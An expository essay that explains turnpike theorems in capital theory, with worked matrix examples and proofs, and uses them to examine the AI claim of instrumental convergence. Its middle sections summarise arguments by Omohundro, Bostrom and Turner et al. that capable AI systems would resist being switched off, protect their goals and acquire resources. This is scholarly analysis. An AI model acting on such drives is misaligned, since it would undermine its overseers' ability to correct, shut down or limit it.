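# Turnpike theorems as an economic analogue of instrumental convergence

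## What is a turnpike theorem, and which claim about AI does it resemble?

A turnpike theorem is a result in capital theory, the branch of economics that studies how an economy builds up its stocks of machines, buildings and other produced goods. It concerns a planner who starts with certain stocks, wants different ones at a distant date, and looks for the best way to get from one to the other. If the date is far enough away, the best plan soon comes close to a particular pattern of growth, stays near it for most of the time, and turns towards the wanted stocks only near the end. That pattern depends on the technology and not on the target, so a planner who wants ships and one who wants orchards would do much the same thing for most of their plans.

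Instrumental convergence is a similar claim about artificial intelligence. Its proponents argue that AI systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as energy, materials and computing power. The two ideas developed separately. Economists have been proving turnpike theorems from explicit assumptions since about 1960, while the claim about AI began as an informal argument. We can use the theorems to find out what must hold for a claim of this kind to be true.

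### The motorway and the theorem

"Turnpike" is an American word for a toll motorway. The economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow brought it into capital theory in their textbook *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958). The survey *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) reprints the passage. In their analogy, a fast road runs alongside a network of minor roads. A driver going between two neighbouring towns far from the fast road does best on the minor roads. On a long journey, the driver does better to join the fast road, even though this adds some distance at both ends. The fast road stands for the mix of capital that grows most rapidly. The three economists wrote of this mix that "even if it is not the desired one, it is temporarily optimal".

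A capital good is a produced good used to produce other goods, such as a tractor or seed corn. Growth is balanced when all stocks rise by the same factor each period, so their proportions stay fixed. For example, an economy that goes from 100 tonnes of seed and 10 tractors to 110 tonnes and 11 tractors in one period has a growth factor of 1.1. The von Neumann path, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the balanced path with the highest growth factor that the technology permits. In the original theorem, this path is the turnpike. The horizon is the number of periods the planner plans for.

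A detour through a faster-growing mix of goods is worthwhile only over a long enough horizon, because changing the mix destroys a fixed share of the stock while the gain from faster growth compounds. Suppose an economy already holds its goods in the proportions the planner wants, and can grow by 8% a year in those proportions. In another mix it could grow by 10%, but each change of mix destroys a fifth of the stock, and the planner has to change twice, there and back. Over 10 years, the detour leaves the economy with 23% less than staying put. Over 50 years, it leaves 60% more. The break-even point comes after a little more than 24 years.

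The best long plan then has three phases. In the opening phase, whose course depends on the starting stocks, the planner shifts these stocks into the fast-growing mix. The long middle phase is nearly the same for all targets. In the closing phase, the plan leaves the turnpike to reach its particular target. A longer horizon lengthens the middle phase but leaves the other two about the same length. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) compared the whole path to a rope that hangs between two nails and sags towards the ground, which represents the turnpike.

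Samuelson also put the theorem in a single sentence: as the horizon becomes large, the plan spends an indefinitely large fraction of its time within a small distance of the turnpike. The usual modern form is a little stronger. It measures the distance between two stocks by how far their proportions differ. For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a number $N$ such that the best plan spends at most $N$ periods farther than $\varepsilon$ from the turnpike, whatever the horizon $T$. $N$ depends on the tolerance, the technology, the starting stocks and the target, but not on $T$, so the share of time away from the turnpike is at most $N/T$, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. If $N = 12$ and each period is a year, a 24-year plan might spend half its time away from the turnpike, and a 240-year plan at most a twentieth. This limits how many periods are spent away, but not when they occur.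 Hukukane Nikaido published a further argument in 1964 showing that they fall at the beginning and the end.

The results so far assume a planner with an end goal, an objective that depends only on the state at the end of the horizon. For most people and most economies, what happens along the way also matters. A running goal gives a reward in every period, for instance for consumption. A planner with a running goal generally won't want the fastest possible growth, because consumption uses up goods that could have produced more goods. Turnpike theorems exist for running goals too, but the turnpike is then a different state. Such a planner may also discount future rewards. A discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that next period's reward receives relative to this period's. The weights multiply, so at a factor of 0.95 a reward 50 periods ahead counts for about 8% of the same reward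 now, and at 0.99 it counts for about 60%. A planner who discounts heavily therefore acts as if the horizon were short, even when it is long.

### From Ramsey to the proofs of the 1960s

The turnpike theorem draws on two older results. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked how much a nation should save. In his model, which has a single good, the best plan moves the capital stock steadily towards the level that yields the highest sustainable satisfaction. In 1937 von Neumann published a model with many goods and many production processes. It has no separate consumption, because workers' food and housing are treated as inputs to production. He proved that a path of fastest balanced growth exists, together with prices at which the processes in use break even and no process makes a profit.

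Von Neumann's theorem left open why a planner who wanted some other mix of goods should care about this path. Samuelson recalled hearing him lecture on the model at Harvard around 1945 and claim that it needed new mathematics, unrelated to maximisation. Samuelson objected, but backed down when von Neumann offered to bet a cigar on it. He later reckoned that he was still owed half a cigar. The turnpike theorem roughly supplies the link to maximisation that his side of the argument needed. As Khan and Piazza (2009) explain in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, it shows that planners with given starting and final stocks would come close to von Neumann's path, most of the time, on their way to a different mix of goods.

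Khan and Piazza date the subject to a memorandum that Samuelson wrote for the RAND Corporation on 29 June 1949. The idea reached the wider public in the 1958 book. The proof in the book dealt with two sectors, covered only paths near the turnpike, and was not quite complete. Samuelson called his search for a proof during the 1950s fruitless. Roy Radner gave a general proof in 1961 by counting the value that a plan loses in each period it spends away from the turnpike. Later in the decade, Hiroshi Atsumi, David Gale and Lionel McKenzie extended the method to running goals.

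*Two-Sector Growth, Optimal Growth, and the Turnpike* (Spear and Young, 2013) traces how the meaning of "turnpike" changed. By 1976 McKenzie was distinguishing three kinds. In the middle turnpike, which is the classical one, plans with different starting and final stocks run close together in between. In the late turnpike, plans with no final date converge in the distant future, whatever stocks they start with. In the early turnpike, plans with the same starting stocks but different final stocks run close together at first.

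Much of the later literature uses "turnpike" to mean the late turnpike, and Khan and Piazza complain of the confusion. The distinction matters for a comparison with AI because the late turnpike concerns different starting points under one objective, and implies nothing about agents who want different things. The early turnpike is much closer to the AI question of what agents with different aims would do from the same starting point.

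### The claim about AI

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives a short version of the argument, using a chess-playing robot as an example. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so a capable enough robot whose only goal is to play chess will resist being switched off. It will also seek more space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including chess.

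In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. Only the last two have an obvious counterpart in capital theory. The planner in a turnpike theorem cannot be switched off or given new aims, so the theorems don't apply to the robot that guards its switch, except perhaps where further accumulation requires survival.

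Bostrom argues that agents with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, because mature technology could process matter and free energy to serve that goal. Acquiring more would also take little effort, since one self-reproducing space probe could start a colonisation that spreads by itself. He thinks discounting alone would not stop the expansion, because it shrinks the present value of the resources a future probe would use as well as those it would gather. However, an agent may find the investment not worthwhile if it lacks the technology to acquire or convert resources easily, and an agent among equally powerful rivals faces strategic questions that he leaves open. He adds that a convergent reason to gather resources does not make behaviour easy to predict, because a very capable agent may find ways of gathering them that nobody else has thought of.

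The resemblance to a turnpike is clearest in *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A machine that makes diamonds and a machine that makes paperclips may produce end results with almost nothing in common. Their earlier steps could still be very similar, because the most efficient way of moving energy hardly depends on what the energy is for. The article also says that an argument for instrumental convergence must show that a strategy beats its alternatives, not just that it helps with most goals. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco helps a traveller get there, but it is a poor choice if a $400 ticket is available. Turnpike theorems meet this standard within their models, because they are about plans that are at least as good as every other feasible plan, but most informal arguments for instrumental convergence do not meet it.

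AI researchers have noticed the relation. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, proved theorems on when the best policies for many different reward functions lead towards states with more options. Their example of instrumental convergence is much like the one in the 1958 textbook: someone who has to reach a randomly chosen point on Earth as fast as possible will probably begin by driving to the nearest airport. Their related work section says that turnpike theory "studies a similar notion", namely that certain paths of accumulation are more likely to be optimal. The final version, retitled *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, no longer calls the notion similar. It describes turnpike theory as studying how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal, and lists it as one of several examples of convergence, alongside convergent evolution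 in biology and the edge detectors that image-recognition networks reliably learn.

The more cautious wording seems right, though "tend to" fits the economics only loosely. Turner and colleagues draw goals at random and ask how many favour a given course of action. A turnpike theorem instead specifies a class of goals and holds for every goal in it, provided the horizon is long enough. It does not cover goals outside that class.

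### Three claims inside the analogy

The argument from turnpike theorems to instrumental convergence depends on three separate claims, and the theorems support some of them better than others.

One claim is that agents with different goals share a path. Turnpike theorems support this claim most strongly, because it is close to what the classical theorem states. But the planners in that theorem all use the same technology, and their goals differ only in how much of each good they want at the end. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. Whether a turnpike theorem applies to goals like these depends on whether they can be described as final stocks of goods, or as suitable goals about what happens along the way.

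Another claim is that the shared path consists of gathering general resources. In the theorem, the turnpike is the mix of goods that grows fastest, and a mix can grow fast without having many uses. If rabbits and clover outgrew everything else in an economy, the turnpike would be rabbits and clover, so long as the planner could still get from there to the target. Omohundro and Bostrom value matter and energy because they can be converted into almost anything. The goods on the turnpike must also be in the right proportions. Clover beyond what the rabbits can eat adds nothing to growth, whereas on Omohundro's account more of each basic resource is nearly always better.

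The remaining claim is that goals become visible only late. If the closing phase has a bounded length and the middle phase is the same for every planner, an observer who watches the stocks during the middle phase learns a good deal about the technology but very little about the target. Arbital gives a similar example, in which a visitor to a distant planet finds a huge structure of pipes and superconducting cables and infers that some intelligence built it to move materials and energy efficiently, but still has no idea what it is for. The claim can fail even when the stocks follow the same path, because two planners with running goals may accumulate identical stocks of machines while one consumes wine and the other books. Anyone who looks at their consumption can then tell them apart from the first year.

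## Why does the fastest-growing mix of goods win whatever the target?

Over a long horizon, faster growth outweighs the fixed loss from changing the mix of goods. Proving this requires a way to compare stocks of different goods, such as 100 tractors and 100 tonnes of seed. Radner valued them at prices from von Neumann's model of growth.

### The von Neumann model

Von Neumann described production as a list of activities. An activity takes in certain amounts of goods at the start of a period and delivers other goods at the end. The input matrix $A$ records, in row $i$ and column $j$, how much of good $i$ activity $j$ uses when it runs at unit level. The output matrix $B$ records how much of good $i$ it delivers. If $x$ is the list of activity levels, the economy uses up $Ax$ and ends the period with $Bx$. It can grow in balance by a factor $\alpha$ if

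$$Bx \ge \alpha Ax.$$

Output then covers $\alpha$ times the inputs, so every activity can run at $\alpha$ times its old level in the next period. The matching condition on the list of prices $p$ is

$$pB \le \alpha pA.$$

This means that no activity turns its inputs into goods worth more than $\alpha$ times as much. If $\alpha$ is also the interest factor, so that a producer who borrows 100 has to repay $100\alpha$, no activity makes a profit.

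For simplicity, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann 1945, the English translation of the 1937 paper) assumes constant returns, so doubling an activity's inputs doubles its outputs. It also assumes that labour and natural resources never run short, that workers consume only necessities, and that producers reinvest everything else. A machine that goes into an activity comes out one period older and counts as a different good. One activity may produce several goods at once, and there may be more activities than goods, so part of the problem is to find which activities the economy will use.

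*The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* (Zalai, 2003) names the two rules that settle this question. Under the Rule of Free Goods, a good in surplus has a price of zero. Under the Rule of Idle Activities, producers don't run an activity that makes a loss. Zalai also cites the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who praised the new methods in von Neumann's paper but thought its huge influence showed what can come of "a paper that is not very good economics".

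For a small example, suppose there are two goods and one activity for each. Making one unit of good 1 takes 0.2 units of good 1 and 0.4 of good 2. Making one unit of good 2 takes 0.3 units of good 1 and 0.1 of good 2. In matrix form,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.3\\ 0.4 & 0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With 100 units of each good, this economy can make 200 of each. Making 200 units of good 1 uses 40 units of good 1 and 80 of good 2. Making 200 units of good 2 uses the remaining 60 units of good 1 and 20 of good 2. So at a 1:1 mix, the economy doubles every period, and $\alpha = 2$.

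### Why nothing earns a profit at the highest growth factor

The turnpike prices in this example are 4 for good 1 and 3 for good 2. At these prices, the inputs for a unit of good 1 cost $0.2\times4+0.4\times3=2$, and the unit is worth 4. The inputs for a unit of good 2 cost $0.3\times4+0.1\times3=1.5$, and the unit is worth 3. Both activities double the value of their inputs, so both break even when the interest factor is 2.

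We can also use these prices to prove that no other mix grows faster. If some mix let every stock grow by a factor of 2.1, the total value of the stocks would grow by at least that factor. But at these prices, no mix can more than double in value. Once we have one suitable list of prices, we therefore don't need to check every possible mix.

Such prices always exist, and the example shows where they come from. To double, the economy has to put back two units for each unit it uses. Making a unit of good 1 therefore leaves a surplus of 0.6 of good 1 (one unit made, less twice the 0.2 used) and a shortfall of 0.8 of good 2. Making a unit of good 2 leaves a shortfall of 0.6 of good 1 and a surplus of 0.8 of good 2. By making a little more of one good and a little less of the other, the economy can in effect exchange 0.6 of good 1 for 0.8 of good 2. Both amounts are worth 2.4 when good 1 is priced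 at 4 and good 2 at 3.

The argument for any number of goods is similar. Let $\alpha$ be the highest possible growth factor, and consider all the combinations of surplus and shortfall, $(B-\alpha A)x$, that the economy can produce. None of them has a surplus of every good, because the economy could then grow faster than $\alpha$. These combinations form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. The combinations with a surplus of every good form another convex set. Since the two sets do not overlap, a flat surface fits between them (a line for two goods, a plane for three). The direction at right angles to this surface gives a list of prices, none of them negative, at which no feasible combination has a positive value. Applied to each activity separately, this is the condition $pB\le\alpha pA$.

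Von Neumann gave a harder proof, using a generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. He studied the ratio $pBx/pAx$, the value of all outputs divided by the value of all inputs. In equilibrium, changing the activity levels alone cannot raise this ratio and changing the prices alone cannot lower it, much as neither player in a solved two-person game can gain by changing strategy.

One more line of algebra links growth to interest. Suppose that some mix $x$ grows by a factor $g$, and that at some prices $p$ no activity makes a profit when the interest factor is $\beta$. Then

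$$g\,pAx \;\le\; pBx \;\le\; \beta\,pAx,$$

so $g\le\beta$, provided that output has a positive value. No growth factor can exceed any interest factor of this kind, and at the equilibrium the two meet. The highest growth factor is therefore also the lowest interest factor at which nobody can make a profit. Von Neumann secured the positive value by assuming that every good takes part in every activity, as an input or an output. This also rules out economies that split into separate parts. The assumptions don't guarantee that $\alpha$ is above 1, since the available activities may be so unproductive that the best the economy can do is shrink slowly.

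### Two targets, worked backwards

Suppose two planners each run a copy of the two-good economy. At the end of the horizon, one wants as much of good 1 as possible and no good 2, and the other wants only good 2. Because each good has a single technique, the final stocks determine what each planner must hold at every earlier date. To finish with stocks $y_T$, the economy needs $y_{T-1}=Ay_T$ one period before the end, $A^2y_T$ two periods before, and so on.

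To end with one unit of good 1, the planner needs 0.2 units of good 1 and 0.4 of good 2 one period earlier, so good 1 is a third of that stock. To have that stock, the planner needs 0.16 units of good 1 and 0.12 of good 2 a period before that, when good 1 is 57% of the total. The table continues the calculation for both targets.

| Periods before the end | Share of good 1 if the target is only good 1 | Share of good 1 if the target is only good 2 | Gap in percentage points |
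|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 33% | 75% | 42 |
| 2 | 57% | 41% | 16 |
| 3 | 47% | 54% | 7 |
| 4 | 51% | 49% | 3 |
| 5 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 1 |

Five periods before the end, the two planners hold almost the same stocks, although their targets are entirely different. Each good's share of the stocks swings up and down from period to period because producing either good uses more of the other good than of itself. A planner who wants good 1 at the end therefore needs mostly good 2 one period earlier, and mostly good 1 the period before that.

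The gap shrinks by a factor of about 0.4 with each step back, which follows from the eigenvalues of $A$. An eigenvector of a matrix is a mix that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. $A$ halves the mix $(1,1)$, so one eigenvalue is 0.5. It multiplies the mix $(3,-4)$ by $-0.2$. This mix contains a negative amount and could not exist as a stock, but it serves to describe departures from the 1:1 mix. Any target is a sum $a(1,1)+b(3,-4)$, and $k$ periods before the end the planner needs

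$$A^k y_T = 0.5^k\,a\,(1,1) + (-0.2)^k\,b\,(3,-4).$$

The departure shrinks faster than the balanced part. Their ratio is multiplied by $-0.2/0.5=-0.4$ at each step, and the minus sign produces the swings. If the target is good 1 alone, $a=4/7$ and $b=1/7$; if it is good 2 alone, $a=3/7$ and $b=-1/7$. The target affects the formula only through $a$ and $b$, and its influence on the proportions fades at the same rate whatever their values.

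The starting stocks matter too. Suppose the economy begins with 100 units of good 1 and 60 of good 2, and the planner wants only good 1 after five periods. Each final unit requires 0.01772 units of good 1 and 0.01804 of good 2 at the start. Good 2 runs out first, so the planner ends with about 3,326 units of good 1 and never uses 41 of the original 100. Because there is only one way to make each good, the planner can only leave the surplus idle, so the opening phase ends at once.

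### Radner's theorem

Most economies have several ways of making a good, so the planner can't compute backwards without knowing which ones to use. Turnpike prices help with this choice, and Radner's proof relies on them. The Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory (SAET, 2022) singles out "the sheer elegance of the proof" among Radner's contributions to capital theory.

Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, a reprint of the 1961 paper, identifies two conditions as the most restrictive. The first is that the planner's preferences are homogeneous, so doubling the final stocks always multiplies their score by the same number. A simple case is a planner who wants as many copies as possible of some bundle $\bar y$, such as three ships and a dock. Write $\rho(z)$ for the number of copies that the final stocks $z$ contain. A planner who wants fifty ships and has no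 use for more does not meet this condition, and has no particular reason to grow as fast as possible. The second condition is that, at turnpike prices, the turnpike pattern of production breaks even and every other pattern makes a loss.

The proof begins with a value-loss lemma. Fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and consider every mix of activities whose proportions differ from those of the turnpike by at least $\varepsilon$. By assumption, each of these mixes multiplies the value of its inputs by less than $\alpha$. The lemma adds that they all fall short by at least some fixed margin, so that there is a number $\delta<1$ with

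$$pBx\le\delta\,\alpha\,pAx$$

for every such mix. This is true because the possible proportions at distance $\varepsilon$ or more form a closed and bounded set, and the ratio of $pBx$ to $\alpha pAx$ varies continuously over it. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum somewhere in the set. Since the ratio is below 1 everywhere, its maximum is below 1 too, and this maximum can serve as $\delta$.

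The best plan must score at least as well as a simple comparison path. Suppose the planner starts with a stock $y_0$ that contains some of every good, and let $\hat y$ be a stock in turnpike proportions. The planner throws away whatever does not fit these proportions and keeps $c\hat y$. The economy then grows along the turnpike for all $T$ periods and ends with $\alpha^Tc\hat y$, from which the planner picks out the wanted goods. This path scores $\alpha^Tc\,\rho(\hat y)$. It wastes goods at the start and the end, but the share wasted does not depend on $T$.

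The value of the best plan's stocks also has an upper limit. No period can multiply the value by more than $\alpha$, and a period spent farther than $\varepsilon$ from the turnpike can multiply it by at most $\delta\alpha$. If the best plan spends $\tau$ such periods, the final stocks $y_T$ are worth at most $\delta^\tau\alpha^Tpy_0$. These stocks contain $\rho(y_T)$ copies of the wanted bundle, and each copy is worth $p\bar y$. We assume that this is more than zero. Putting the pieces together gives

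$$p\bar y\;\alpha^Tc\,\rho(\hat y)\;\le\;p\bar y\;\rho(y_T)\;\le\;py_T\;\le\;\delta^\tau\alpha^T\,py_0.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the best plan does at least as well as the comparison path. The middle one holds because the final stocks include the wanted bundles, and the right-hand one holds because of the value losses.

The factor $\alpha^T$ appears at both ends of the chain and cancels, and the horizon disappears with it. Let $\theta$ be the share of the upper limit $\alpha^Tpy_0$ that the comparison path secures, so that $\theta=c\,\rho(\hat y)\,p\bar y/py_0$. Then $\delta^\tau\ge\theta$, or

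$$\tau\le\frac{\ln(1/\theta)}{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the number of periods spent away from the turnpike. This bound is the $N$ in the usual statement of the theorem, and the target affects it only through $\theta$.

As a numerical example of the formula, suppose the two-good economy also has an inferior technique for good 1, which uses 0.5 of good 1 and 0.2 of good 2 to make one unit. At turnpike prices the inputs are worth 2.6 and the output is worth 4, so value grows 1.54-fold instead of 2-fold. A period in which all the inputs go into this technique therefore keeps only 77% of the attainable value. If the comparison path reaches a tenth of the upper limit, the best plan can include at most eight such periods, because eight leave 12% of the limit and nine leave only 9%, less than the comparison path delivers.

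The maximum number of periods a plan can spend off the turnpike rises steeply as the departures get smaller. If only half of the inputs by value go into the inferior technique, the maximum is 18 periods, and if a tenth do, it is 98. The theorem may therefore be useful only for long plans if the plan is required to stay very near the turnpike.

Suppose the economy starts with 100 units of good 1 and 60 of good 2, which are together worth 580. On the comparison path, the planner keeps 60 units of each good and throws away the unwanted one at the end. The share of the limit this secures, $\theta$, is 41% if the target is good 1 and 31% if it is good 2. The best plan can therefore use the inferior technique for at most 3 full periods if the target is good 1 and 4 if it is good 2.

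Even the best plan uses the inferior technique at the start, because that technique needs less of the scarce good 2 and so can turn some of the idle surplus of good 1 into something useful. With it, the economy can reach 152 units of each good after one period instead of 120. The best plan can therefore include some value loss while the economy is getting on or off the turnpike, and the theorem limits the total.

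The argument assumes that the planner can get onto the turnpike and leave it for the target. A planner who starts with none of some essential good can't reach the turnpike by throwing things away, and a target may include goods that the turnpike economy doesn't make. The proof still works if the planner can build the missing stocks in a fixed number of periods, because this again loses only a fixed share. Koopmans's *Economic Growth at a Maximal Rate* (1964), an exposition with two goods and a variant of Radner's theorem, has a section on access to and from the von Neumann path.

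### When every activity breaks even

Radner's proof does not cover the original two-good economy, which has one technique for each good. Both activities break even at turnpike prices, so every combination of them does too. The planner who wants only good 1 holds a 33:67 mix one period before the end, which is far from the turnpike, yet the value of the stocks doubles in that period. The proof therefore has no value loss to count, and $\delta$ would have to be 1.

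The two planners converge because an economy off the turnpike can't keep using its full stock for long, even though it loses no value. If it makes full use of a 33:67 stock, it produces only good 1 and then halts, because both activities need good 2. A 57:43 stock lasts one period longer. Going forwards in time, each departure from 1:1 grows by a factor of 2.5 per period relative to the total, the inverse of the 0.4 factor by which it shrinks going backwards. A plan that wastes nothing must therefore stay extremely close to the turnpike until the end is near. The eigenvalues keep plans close to the turnpike in this economy, as value loss does in Radner's.

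McKenzie called the set of all production patterns that break even at turnpike prices the "von Neumann facet". In the two-activity economy, the facet contains every combination of the activities. More generally, in any economy with a finite list of activities, if two separate industries operate on the turnpike, both break even there and so does any combination of them. Radner's uniqueness condition then fails. The condition holds if a single activity makes all the goods jointly, or in models where total output responds smoothly to changes in the mix. An economy in which farms and factories run side by side under constant returns will normally have a larger facet than the condition allows.

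A theorem for such an economy needs two stages. First, value loss forces the plan close to the facet, because patterns off the facet make losses. A separate argument must then show that plans on the facet approach the turnpike. McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976) extended the value-loss method to models with a facet of this kind. The economy with the inferior technique is a small example. Radner's inequality limits how often the planner can use that technique, and the eigenvalues of the two better activities imply that plans on the facet approach the turnpike.

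### How strong are the different theorems?

Nikaido's 1964 argument keeps Radner's approach, including the uniqueness assumption, and shows that the periods away from the turnpike come at the beginning and end. If the best plan comes very close to the turnpike at two dates, it will not move far away in between. Suppose the stocks are in the ratio 51:49 at both dates and the turnpike is 1:1. The planner could instead discard the small excess at the earlier date and follow the turnpike to the later one. To be sure of matching the original plan in both goods, this alternative has to make up about 4% in value. If the original plan loses 23% in even one period in between, it loses far more than that, so it cannot be the best. Radner's theorem guarantees that a long plan comes this close to the turnpike in all but a fixed number of periods. Larger departures can therefore occur only before the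 first of these close approaches or after the last.

Michio Morishima's 1961 proof deals with the facet by restricting the technology. It assumes that there is no joint production, so each activity makes only one good, that the choice of techniques is finite, and that the goods depend on one another in a way that rules out permanent cycles. Every optimal plan has its own prices, which measure how much an extra unit of a good in a given period would add to the final result. Without joint production, the price of a good equals the cost of making it by the cheapest technique, at the previous period's prices. We can therefore approach the turnpike from both ends, tracing prices forwards from the start and the required stocks backwards from the target.

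In the example with the inferior technique, that technique is the cheaper way to make good 1 only if good 1 costs less than two thirds as much as good 2. When the economy starts with 100 and 60 units of the two goods and has a long horizon, the ratio of good 1's price to good 2's starts at two thirds, and the planner uses both techniques. The ratio then moves to 1.78, 1.19, 1.40 and 1.31, approaching the turnpike ratio of 1.33. Whatever the starting stocks and the target, the inferior technique can be worth using only in the first two periods. After that, the plan uses only the turnpike techniques, and the backward calculation applies. The plan is therefore near the turnpike except in a fixed number of periods at each end. This result is as strong as Nikaido's and does not need Radner's uniqueness condition.

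In this example, going forwards in time, departures in prices are multiplied by $-0.4$ each period and so shrink, while departures in quantities are multiplied by the reciprocal, $-2.5$, and so grow. A later turnpike theorem of Morishima's, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, derives the long-run approach to balanced growth from such reciprocal pairs. According to Khan and Piazza, Samuelson's original programme also amounted to showing that the equations for the best path have paired roots. One root in each pair describes how the influence of the start dies away, and the other describes how the influence of the target builds up. Together they give the best path the shape of the hanging rope in Samuelson's Nobel lecture.

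McKenzie's theorem of 1963 allowed for durable capital as well as a choice of techniques, in what he called a generalised Leontief model, after Wassily Leontief's tables of what industries buy from one another. Plans on the facet can circle the turnpike for ever in this model, so McKenzie needed a further condition to rule that out. His conclusion is also weaker than Radner's. If the horizon is long enough, the fraction of it spent away from the turnpike can be kept as small as one likes, but the number of periods away may have no fixed limit. A plan could spend 10 periods away over a horizon of 100 and 30 over a horizon of 1,000, and still satisfy the theorem.

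Other results are exact but need narrower assumptions. Building on McKenzie's work, Tsukui (1966) showed in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System* that efficient plans lie exactly on the facet for most of the planning period if each industry's technology has flat faces and corners. Dropping the inferior technique for good after two periods is an example. Panek proved a "very strong" theorem that, in an economy with investment and several parallel turnpikes, a plan that reaches the turnpikes stays on them, except perhaps in the last period. In *A Twisted Turnpike*, a study of changing technology, Keeler (1970) found that the theorem for economies without joint production becomes stronger when producers can substitute inputs smoothly instead of choosing from a finite list.

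The theorem fails without Morishima's condition on cycles. Suppose that making a unit of good 1 takes only half a unit of good 2, and making a unit of good 2 takes only half a unit of good 1. At a 1:1 mix this economy also doubles every period. But a planner who wants only good 1 at the end needs only good 2 one period before, only good 1 two periods before, and so on back to the start. A planner who wants only good 2 holds the opposite good in every period, so their stocks never match, however long the horizon. Morishima (1965), in *On the Two Theorems of Growth Economics*, showed that without this condition the turnpike property holds only on average. Here each planner's stocks average out, in a sense, to half of each good, but neither planner ever holds both goods at once.

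If each good also needs 0.01 units of itself, the cycles die out and the turnpike theorem holds again. But the gap between the two planners now shrinks by only 4% per period and takes about 115 periods to fall to one percentage point, compared with five in the earlier example. Both economies satisfy the theorem and roughly double each period, so we can't tell from the theorem or the growth rate how long a "long" horizon has to be.

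## What changes when the agent values consumption along the way?

The planners in the previous section would keep everyone on bare necessities for a century to end up with more of the goods they wanted. A planner who values consumption throughout, such as good meals every year, usually has a different turnpike.

The simplest model has a single good, which people can either consume or keep as capital. Suppose a fixed workforce with a capital stock $k$ produces $k^{1/3}$ units a year, and 5% of the stock wears out each year. A planner who only wants the largest possible stock at a distant date saves everything, so nobody consumes anything along the way. The stock climbs towards 89.4, where replacing worn-out capital takes the whole output of 4.47 units a year.

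### The golden rule

Now suppose the planner wants the highest level of consumption that can last for ever. Let $f(k)$ be output per worker, $d$ the share of capital that wears out each year, and $n$ the growth rate of the population. To keep capital per worker constant, the economy has to replace what wears out and equip the new workers, which takes $(d+n)k$. People can consume the rest:

$$c=f(k)-(d+n)k.$$

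Consumption is highest where one more unit of capital adds exactly as much output as it takes to maintain, so that

$$f'(k)=d+n.$$

The left-hand side is the marginal product of capital. In the example the population is constant, so the condition is $\tfrac13k^{-2/3}=0.05$, and $k$ is 17.2. Output is 2.58. The economy saves a third of it, 0.86, to replace worn-out capital and consumes the other 1.72.

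According to the scientific background to Edmund Phelps's 2006 Nobel Prize, Phelps showed in 1961 that the best saving rate equals capital's share of national income, which is a third in this example. This is called the "golden rule", after the maxim about treating others as oneself, because every generation saves at the same rate. Phelps presented the result as a story in which Oiko Nomos wins a prize by guessing the best saving rate for the kingdom of Solowia (HET Website, *Neoclassical Optimal Growth*).

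Holding more than the golden rule stock forever is wasteful. An economy that maintains a stock of 30 can consume 1.61 a year. If it ran the stock down to 17.2, it could consume the surplus 12.8 units at once and 1.72 a year from then on, so every generation would be at least as well off. The Phelps–Koopmans theorem generalizes this result. As Ray states it in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, a path is inefficient if all the levels its stock keeps returning to in the long run lie above the golden rule.

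This limits accumulation for all planners who value only consumption and have no end date, however patient. The planner with the end goal exceeds that limit, accumulating more than five times the golden rule stock.

### What a discount rate does

The golden rule identifies the best stock to have, but the background to Phelps's Nobel Prize points out that it ignores the sacrifice needed to reach it. People alive today may have to consume less so that later generations benefit. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the planner weighs the present against the future. A discount rate $r$ corresponds to a discount factor of $1/(1+r)$, so a rate of 5% gives a factor of about 0.95.

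To find the turnpike, suppose that the economy is already in a steady state with a constant population, and consider saving one more unit this year and consuming the proceeds next year. The cost is one unit's worth of utility now, $u'(c)$. The gain is $1-d+f'(k)$ units next year, each worth $u'(c)/(1+r)$. At the best steady state, the two must be equal:

$$u'(c)=\frac{1-d+f'(k)}{1+r}\,u'(c).$$

Consumption is the same in both years, so $u'(c)$ cancels and leaves $f'(k)=d+r$. If the population grows, the proceeds have to be shared among more people, and the condition becomes

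$$f'(k)=d+n+r,$$

exactly in continuous time and very nearly with yearly periods. This is the modified golden rule. The table gives the resulting stocks in the example, with the end-goal planner for comparison.

| Planner | Turnpike stock | Yearly output | Yearly consumption | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End goal only | 89.4 | 4.47 | 0 | 100% |
| Running goal, no discounting | 17.2 | 2.58 | 1.72 | 33% |
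| Running goal, 1% discount rate | 13.1 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 28% |
| Running goal, 5% discount rate | 6.1 | 1.83 | 1.52 | 17% |

A little impatience moves the turnpike a long way because sustainable consumption hardly changes with capital near its maximum. At a 1% discount rate, the planner holds 24% less capital than under the golden rule and gives up only 1% of long-run consumption.

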